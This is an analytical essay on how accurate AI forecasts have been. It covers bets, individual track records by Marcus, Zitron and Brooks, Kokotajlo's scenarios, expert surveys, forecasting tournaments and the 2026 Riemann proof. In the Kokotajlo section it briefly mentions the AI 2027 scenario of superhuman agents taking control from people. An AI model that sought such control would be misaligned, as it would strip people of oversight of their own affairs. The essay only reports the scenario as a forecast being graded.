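In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, the economist with the long run of winning bets, bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett at even odds that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics midterm. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which got an A on the same midterm. Caplan, who had marked it himself, published the result and admitted that it had surprised him. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but were right about GPT-4.

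Caplan was wrong to judge how far the technology had to go from the earlier model's D alone, because the technology was improving. Three years before that model took the exam, almost no program could have attempted one like it.

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of an essay he published in March 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He opened it with Hinton's remark about radiologists. He argued that larger networks were becoming more fluent without becoming reliable or really understanding, and that the gains from size might soon run out. He also argued that progress would require combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

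If the title of Marcus's essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", meant that progress was about to stall, it was badly wrong, as GPT-4 alone showed within a year. Other parts of the essay were more accurate. Models still invent facts, though less often. Many of them now also run ordinary programs and use proof checkers, and Marcus has claimed this as support for his hybrid approach. He is partly right, but a large neural network still decides what to run, and engineers improved it largely by methods he thought were nearly exhausted. The title gives no date or measure for the wall, so Marcus and his critics can each choose the reading that suits them.

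### Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, in which he argues that AI is close to useless and that the companies selling it are heading for collapse. His forecasts are much easier to grade than Marcus's because he has often given numbers and dates. Luu graded them in 2026 in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, four years after scoring the futurists. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for correct or incorrect ones, then read the original posts and removed predictions that were too vague to settle or bound to come true. Two of the items below come from the part of Luu's list that Tsai reproduces in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026).

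| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company", and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini models by the end of 2025 is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Language models cannot get much better than they were in 2024 | They got much better |
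| The coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion | It sold in 2026 for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble will burst by the end of June 2026 | It did not |

Zitron's confidence makes his record worse. He wrote that somebody at Google ought to lose their job over the Gemini target, and named the chief executive. Zitron gave no figure, but Luu reads his rhetoric as implying at least 99.9999% certainty for some claims. One wrong forecast at that level gets a log-score penalty of 13.8, compared with 4.61 at 99%.

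Luu openly dislikes Zitron's work, and nobody else checked which predictions went on the list. After publication, a reader pointed out that one entry was about GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Luu corrected it and expects there are more mistakes. But Luu also rejected a popular claim that Zitron had wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

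When *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his failed predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot since 2024 (Heer, 2026, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*). In a November 2026 post that does not mention Luu, Zitron complained that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that being early is "the same thing as being wrong" (Zitron, 2026, *Premium*). That complaint is reasonable for bubbles, since someone who warned in 1998 that internet shares were overpriced was two years early but still worth listening to. Kurzweil defends his late predictions in much the same way.

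The defence does not work for Zitron's forecast about capabilities, because the models of 2026 are better than those of 2024, whatever happens to share prices. A reader quoted by Tsai makes a better case for Zitron by ignoring that forecast and keeping his economic claims, that customers may switch to cheaper open models and that companies may be building more data centres than anyone will need. Both could still prove right. Zitron has written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and since late 2025 he has made fewer forecasts that could be proved right or wrong.

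### Brooks's yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has graded them every New Year since. For many he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for others he gave a year by which it would, or wrote "not in my lifetime".

He mainly argued that robots and driverless cars would arrive much later than their makers promised, and he was mostly right. Several carmakers had talked of fully driverless cars by about 2021, but people still cannot buy one that drives itself everywhere. He also forecast that a widely agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would appear between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this forecast, which is generous because they are a form of deep learning.

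Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He wrote that no service in a major American city would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. By 2024 Waymo was selling such rides to the public in San Francisco. Brooks objects that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, but on a plain reading his prediction was off by eight years.

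A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than 2032" can be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be proved right until 2032. Most of a doubter's correct forecasts therefore count as pending for years, while the wrong ones are counted as soon as they fail. This makes Brooks's interim record look slightly worse than it is. The reverse is true for optimists.

Brooks remains scathing about robots. When Marcus asked him about Musk's forecast for humanoid robots, he called it a "hallucination" and said that none now in use comes anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity. Their current performance is good evidence about the next year or two but, as Caplan found with his midterm, weaker evidence about a date as distant as 2035.

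### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that covers the following years one at a time, each his best guess at what would follow from the year before. He went back over it with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

He expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, with models that cost over $100 million to train and earned the money back. He foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that researchers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, in groups he called "bureaucracies" and people now call agent frameworks. He predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant,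 with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots and no jump in economic growth. Chatbots now have over a billion users.

Other parts were wrong. The chip shortage that he thought would ease in 2024 got worse because new factories opened late. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate networks for liberals and conservatives, but it has not. He thought companies would make agents by training language models to play games such as *Diplomacy*, but they trained the models on problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead.

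Kokotajlo's method was to take the technology of 2021, ask what the obvious next step would be, and then ask again. A model that predicts text can be turned into a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works, and several chatbots can check one another. The order of events followed from this reasoning, but he says he was lucky with the exact years. The story has no probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Collier, who calls its accuracy frightening, was also not a hostile reviewer.

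His next long forecast gives some idea of how much was luck. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI agents becoming superhuman and able to take control from people within a few years. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026). They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, according to the blog of the company Apolo. At that rate, each year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Most of the qualitative predictions came true, and OpenAI's revenue reached the forecast level of about $18 billion a year. That is a good first year for such an extreme scenario, although its most dramatic events are predicted for later years.

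### Why Matthews dismissed AI in 2015

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed that so many of them were talking about AI. He argued in *Vox* that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting them from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) explains how he came to make this argument, which he now thinks was obviously mistaken.

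He had relied on two rules of thumb. If AI were going to matter so much, he reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for the shock, and neither was happening. He also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outwit a person.

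These rules are sensible and would have led to the right answer about most technologies that small groups of enthusiasts have expected to change the world. Matthews himself mentions one such group, the Extropians, futurists with a poor record. But the rules lead to the same answer every time, so they fail in the cases where being right matters most. Most of the experts whose silence reassured him had not studied the question.

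Matthews now puts much more trust in the people who took AI seriously early on. He is extremely sceptical when they talk about economic growth of 30% a year, but no longer dismissive. He notes that some of their recent forecasts were too cautious. For example, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and it was on course for $650–700 billion. But Matthews picked these examples because they had impressed him, and he now works for a foundation that has long funded AI safety. His essay is therefore better evidence of how he went wrong than of how often these people are right.

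### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

- Four are tasks for ordinary adults: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing accurate obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
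- Two are for professionals: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are for the most gifted: writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The first three must involve little or no human help.

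If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Taken at face value, these odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus needs to give himself only 9%, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the winner gains only the choice of charity, and the money is a weaker sign of conviction than it seems.

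Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges find that it can write neither prize-worthy books nor prize-worthy screenplays, it has to manage everything else, including the Nobel-calibre science. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

The judges have not ruled yet. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is hard to accept, because Claude has already turned new computer science research into proofs that a computer can check, and Luu describes getting an AI to build a complete text-search engine with a few minutes of human effort. Marcus can reach that figure only by reading words like "reliably" and "bug-free" very strictly. The proof task, for instance, now requires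 success on 20 papers out of 20. On the other hand, under the terms, a task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, even if no one has done it, which favours Brundage.

The science task is now the most interesting. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the community around the proof checker Lean has confirmed it, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but says that Alpöge guided the work for months and that AI could not have done it alone. That objection is fair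 under the terms of the bet, but it does not apply to the faster 3SUM algorithm, which Claude found without further human input. The judges would still have to decide whether that result is of Nobel calibre.

### How much one person's record can tell us

Bets are the cleanest evidence here because both sides agree on the terms before they know the answer. The best recent example is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Three people have staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and two others have staked $240,000 that it will not. Official statistics will determine who wins.

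Even so, the result will show less than the winners are likely to claim. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth above 20%. The philosopher William MacAskill, who staked $10,000 on it, could be betting sensibly even if he thinks he will probably lose, so normal growth would hardly count against his judgment.

Most personal records are also short. By AI Forecast Ledger's count in August 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Even if half of all such forecasts came true, a random sample of five would contain at most one success about 19% of the time. The site's sample was not random, because it sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the wildest.

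The choice of target matters even more when a site follows one person. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), which describes itself as satirical and takes suggestions from readers, gives Musk an accuracy of 24% on 73 settled predictions, apparently by giving half marks to the 14 that came true late and the five that partly came true. If only predictions that came true on time count, he got 8 right, or 11%. If late ones also count in full, he got 22 right, or 30%, before any credit for the five partial successes. Readers are unlikely to have suggested many of his dull predictions, so none of these figures is a good measure of how often he is right in general.

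People who grade their own predictions can be honest, as Caplan and Brooks were about results that went against them, but they still decide what their own words meant. Outside graders also have to decide what a prediction meant. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked Aschenbrenner down on a claim about open models, but acknowledged that the claim was still true on a narrower reading.

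An average score can also hide the forecasts that matter. Luu points out that anyone can pad a record with near-certainties. Suppose a forecaster makes five bold predictions at 99% that all fail, then adds 95 trivial ones at 99% that all succeed. The average Brier score is about 0.05, close to a perfect 0, even though the forecaster was wrong every time the answer was in doubt.

The hardest problem is that one person's forecasts about AI are seldom independent. Nearly everything on Zitron's list follows from his belief that the technology does not work, and much of Kokotajlo's story follows from the belief that it would keep improving quickly. Twenty successes or failures of this kind may provide little more evidence than one. Anybody who assumed in 2021 that AI would advance fast would have predicted better than Zitron, Caplan and the Marcus of 2022 without any special insight, but the same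 assumption in 1962 would have made them as wrong as Good.

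## Expert surveys, tournaments and markets on AI

Surveys and tournaments avoid some of the problems with one person's forecasting record, because many people answer the same questions at the same time and the organisers keep the dull answers along with the bold ones. Researchers have surveyed experts about AI since 1972. More recently they have also collected probabilities for events with a deadline, and many of those deadlines have passed.

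### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016) reproduce the results from his graph in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the median answer was fifty years, and the largest group answered more than fifty.

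These computer scientists were more cautious than Simon and Minsky had been a few years earlier. The 18 who said twenty years or less were wrong. The fifty-year answers pointed to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were at least a few years too early.

In 2006 a conference marked fifty years since the meeting at Dartmouth College where AI research began. The organisers polled the audience, which included every surviving participant of the first meeting and many graduate students. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. The wording may partly explain the "never" answers, because "every other aspect" could include being conscious or falling in love.

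Three years later, 21 people answered a questionnaire at a conference on artificial general intelligence, which attracts people who are unusually hopeful about it. They gave a machine an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. Even this group was too pessimistic, since GPT-4 earned an A on Caplan's university economics midterm in 2023.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a survey asking when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081, because some people gave dates centuries away. The more optimistic group was also more likely to reply. Of those who had attended conferences on general AI, 65% responded, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited AI researchers, whose median was 2050.

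The respondents also picked the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. Today's AI came mainly from combining the last three. Many of these experts were therefore willing to give a date without a good idea of how the goal would be reached.

### The AI Impacts surveys

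The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round as a rerun of the first with almost identical questions, which makes the forecast dates easier to compare than those of most polls.

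The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fit a curve through each person's three points and average the curves.

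In the 2016 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 2059 for the second round, which became 2060 after later corrections to the data. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that by October 2023 the date had moved to 2047.

The forecast date moved one year earlier over six years of progress, then thirteen years earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Both grew out of work that had been public for some time, so many researchers probably changed their minds when they saw the products, having paid less attention to the trend behind them. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues, up from two in the earlier ones, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

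Small changes in wording affected the forecasts more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, half of the respondents asked about tasks gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and their answers put this 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The average curve for that question reached 50% in 2116, almost seventy years later than for every task, although it is hard to see what work would be left in an occupation once machines could do every task.

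Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap. They suggest that respondents may have become more cautious because they had just thought about surgeons and truck drivers. Some may also have predicted when employers would actually use the machines, although the question told them not to. The answer had also fallen by 48 years since 2022, which suggests that few respondents held a settled view.

The researchers also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. These are now among the fields where AI has advanced fastest. The respondents were computer scientists, so many were probably thinking of work like their own.

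Only 15% of the people contacted replied, even though most were offered $50. The invitations said little about the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, and the researchers found no sign that non-response had caused a large bias.

### Whether human-level AI is always 25 years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala examined published AI forecasts. They found that a large share put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of when it was made. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a similar rule called Platt's Law, in which the predicted wait is always about thirty years. He suggests that thirty years is a comfortable answer for anyone with no real idea, because it is close enough to interest an audience, too far away for anyone to ask which current project will succeed,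 and probably after the forecaster has retired.

The most recent survey forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which since 2025 has regularly questioned a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range probability forecasts). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

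| When asked | Who answered | Median or 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts' researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts' researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts' researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if this century | 24 |

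The definitions differ, but the wait is clearly not constant. Armstrong and Sotala's pattern may partly reflect a selection effect, since somebody who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than somebody who expects it in two hundred. Polls also reach people who would say "more than fifty years" or "never". But the wait is the same in the last two rows, even though more than two years of very fast progress separate them. Different people answered different questions, so this may be a coincidence, but Platt's Law would predict it.

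The experts are also less confident than the last row suggests. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, and an even chance that it then arrives by 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Their 75% date of 2065 likewise gives an overall chance of about 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s.

Prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power give earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Definitions account for some of the difference, because many markets resolve on a milestone that is easier to reach than "every task" or "every occupation".

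### Which tasks came early and which came late

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but AI Impacts also asked when AI would manage specific tasks, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Alexander compared the experts' median dates for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023. Six tasks had come earlier than expected and six later. The experts correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, but their date for simple Python programs, 2026, was five years too late. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and it could not. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been nearly certain that AI would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

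The 2022 survey repeated the same questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. AI could do nine of the tasks earlier than the experts expected and none later, and eight of the nine dates fell outside the experts' 90% range. AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey. A program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the experts in 2022 did not expect one good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, could do five more of the tasks, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

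Alexander explains both results by the experts' habits. In both surveys, they tended to put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, roughly regardless of the survey's date. The typical task's predicted date moved back three years in the six years between the surveys. In 2016 the medium-sounding tasks really were five to ten years away, so the habit made the experts' forecasts look accurate, but it failed in 2022. The experts of 2022 were also poor at guessing the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

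Forecast dates for individual milestones often change by many years. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave an even chance that AI would write a bestselling novel by 2034. Researchers surveyed three years earlier had given 2059. AI Impacts warns that many questions were worded differently in the 2019 survey, so part of the change may come from the wording.

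The largest known errors are in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 17 years to install the wiring in a new house and 22 to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal. They expected it to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that when AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the date was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, but electricians still wire houses, a task the researchers had expected AI to manage first.

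In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel for forecasts about the same prizes and the reasons behind them. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts argued from the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought that current AI could apply known techniques but not come up with new concepts. Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's recent olympiad results and to a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

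The base rate came from a period when only people were working on the problems, so it was a poor guide once machines were also used. Some of the low forecasts were better justified, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and several forecasters thought this alone ruled out 2027. Their forecasts may have depended more on when the committee could award the prize than on how soon the mathematics would be done.

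Todd compared other forecasts from the panel with results up to October 2026, and most were too low. He had forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

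By early May 2026, a model had nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they would take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the April round opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

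One reason for such misses is the shape of progress on a benchmark. Todd admits that he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A model that has just gone from 2% to 4% looks as if it has hardly moved, and forecasters then expect it to gain another two points when it is about to gain four, and then eight. (This stops working near 100%, where there is no room left to double.)

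Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article is not a neutral audit. He does report that most forecasters were right to be cautious about the economy. They expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none. The panel's numbers also need careful reading, because a forecast of what other experts will say is not quite the same as a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed the answers to a question about what the panel itself would later conclude, and the institute corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

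### Benchmark contests and the question of bias

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on how well AI would do on several benchmarks a year later. On MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best model scored about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they had forecast, however, on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

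A larger tournament gives a better idea of whether forecasters are biased in one direction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, took the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and checked where each outcome fell in the range that Metaculus had forecast. If forecasters have no bias, outcomes should land in the upper half of the range about as often as in the lower half, and in the top tenth about one time in ten.

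Prieto found no bias over all 69 questions together, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

Prieto doubts the conclusion that AI does better on tests than in the world, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One set of questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had had much effect. Later evidence in Todd's article shows that revenue has since exceeded the forecasts too, though economic growth has not.

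The forecasts were only slightly better than guesswork. Metaculus uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and zero is the score for treating every value in the range as equally likely. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this kind on the site. About 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero, despite the prize money. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be wrong by a wide margin. Alexander cites a separate analysis of yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 on all 1,373. Either AI is harder to forecast than most subjects or people write harder questions about it.

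### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough comparison of experts with superforecasters took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people from the two groups 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

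AI progress surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the groups had given to four outcomes that happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

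| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts get 0.835. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have got. The log scores, 3.77 and 2.45, separate the two groups more clearly, because the experts gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

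One miss on a 2.3% forecast does not prove much, and the four misses in the table, like Zitron's, are not independent. Anyone who failed to foresee how much language models' reasoning would improve by 2025 would probably have got all four wrong.

Both groups expected clean energy to advance much faster than it did, so the superforecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and clean energy, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on clean energy.

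The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

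The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. The median forecast of all the participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend.

The participants disagreed widely about the risk that AI or something else would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The organisers had hoped to use the short-range questions to find out whose long-range forecasts to believe, but the more accurate forecasters did not agree with one another either. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and views on each long-run risk were all close to zero.

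That result undermines two common arguments, that the olympiad discredits the superforecasters' lack of concern about AI and that their general record supports it. But 38 questions are not many, and most participants had similar scores, so any real link would be hard to detect. More questions will come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

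### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a good test of how forecasters cope with very fast change, because the problem was famous, the question was clear and people had been forecasting it for years. The hypothesis dates from 1859. One version is that the number of primes up to any given number stays very close to what it would be if each number *x* were prime at random with probability 1/ln *x*.

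The Metaculus forecast was still about 2035 when Levent Alpöge announced his proof, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz, who published the chart, cautions that it overstates the error. Many people don't update their forecasts, so the site's figure is partly an average of what they thought months earlier. He guesses that an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. A median date also isn't enough to calculate a Brier score, because someone whose median is 2035 may still give 2026 a chance of several per cent, and the score depends on that probability.

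Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, and that one of them proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. Despite this warning, he writes, Alpöge's announcement of a full proof was a huge surprise. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that someone asked him at dinner the night before whether AI would still need several more years. He did not predict a proof by the next morning, but he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because the October result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

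Forecasters could not use doubts about the proof to delay revising their views for long. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read, but Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed their computer checks.

AI models also failed to predict the proof, though they are now good forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Yet when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within forty days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. That answer gets a log-score penalty of 7.6, twice the superforecasters' penalty for the olympiad. Claude recognised afterwards that its biggest mistake was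 to overlook what the question implied, since people seldom ask for the odds of a 167-year-old problem being solved within forty days unless something has happened.

The news then moved a real-money prediction market on another problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson now considers it the greatest open question in mathematics. Within about a week, the market price for a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50%.

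A rise from 5% to 50% needs very strong evidence, because it moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. To justify it, a Riemann proof in 2026 would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is solved before 2028 as if it is not. That is possible only if the proof had at most about a 5% chance without a P versus NP solution by then. Most forecasters would have given it less than that in early November, but they had also just learned that they were poor judges of what was likely in mathematics.

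The other possibility is that 5% was too low to begin with. Mowshowitz thinks it was, but he still calls the jump an overreaction. He considers the 16% chance traders gave to a verified answer by the end of 2026 too high, and their prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

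## How to weigh a doubter's forecast against an enthusiast's

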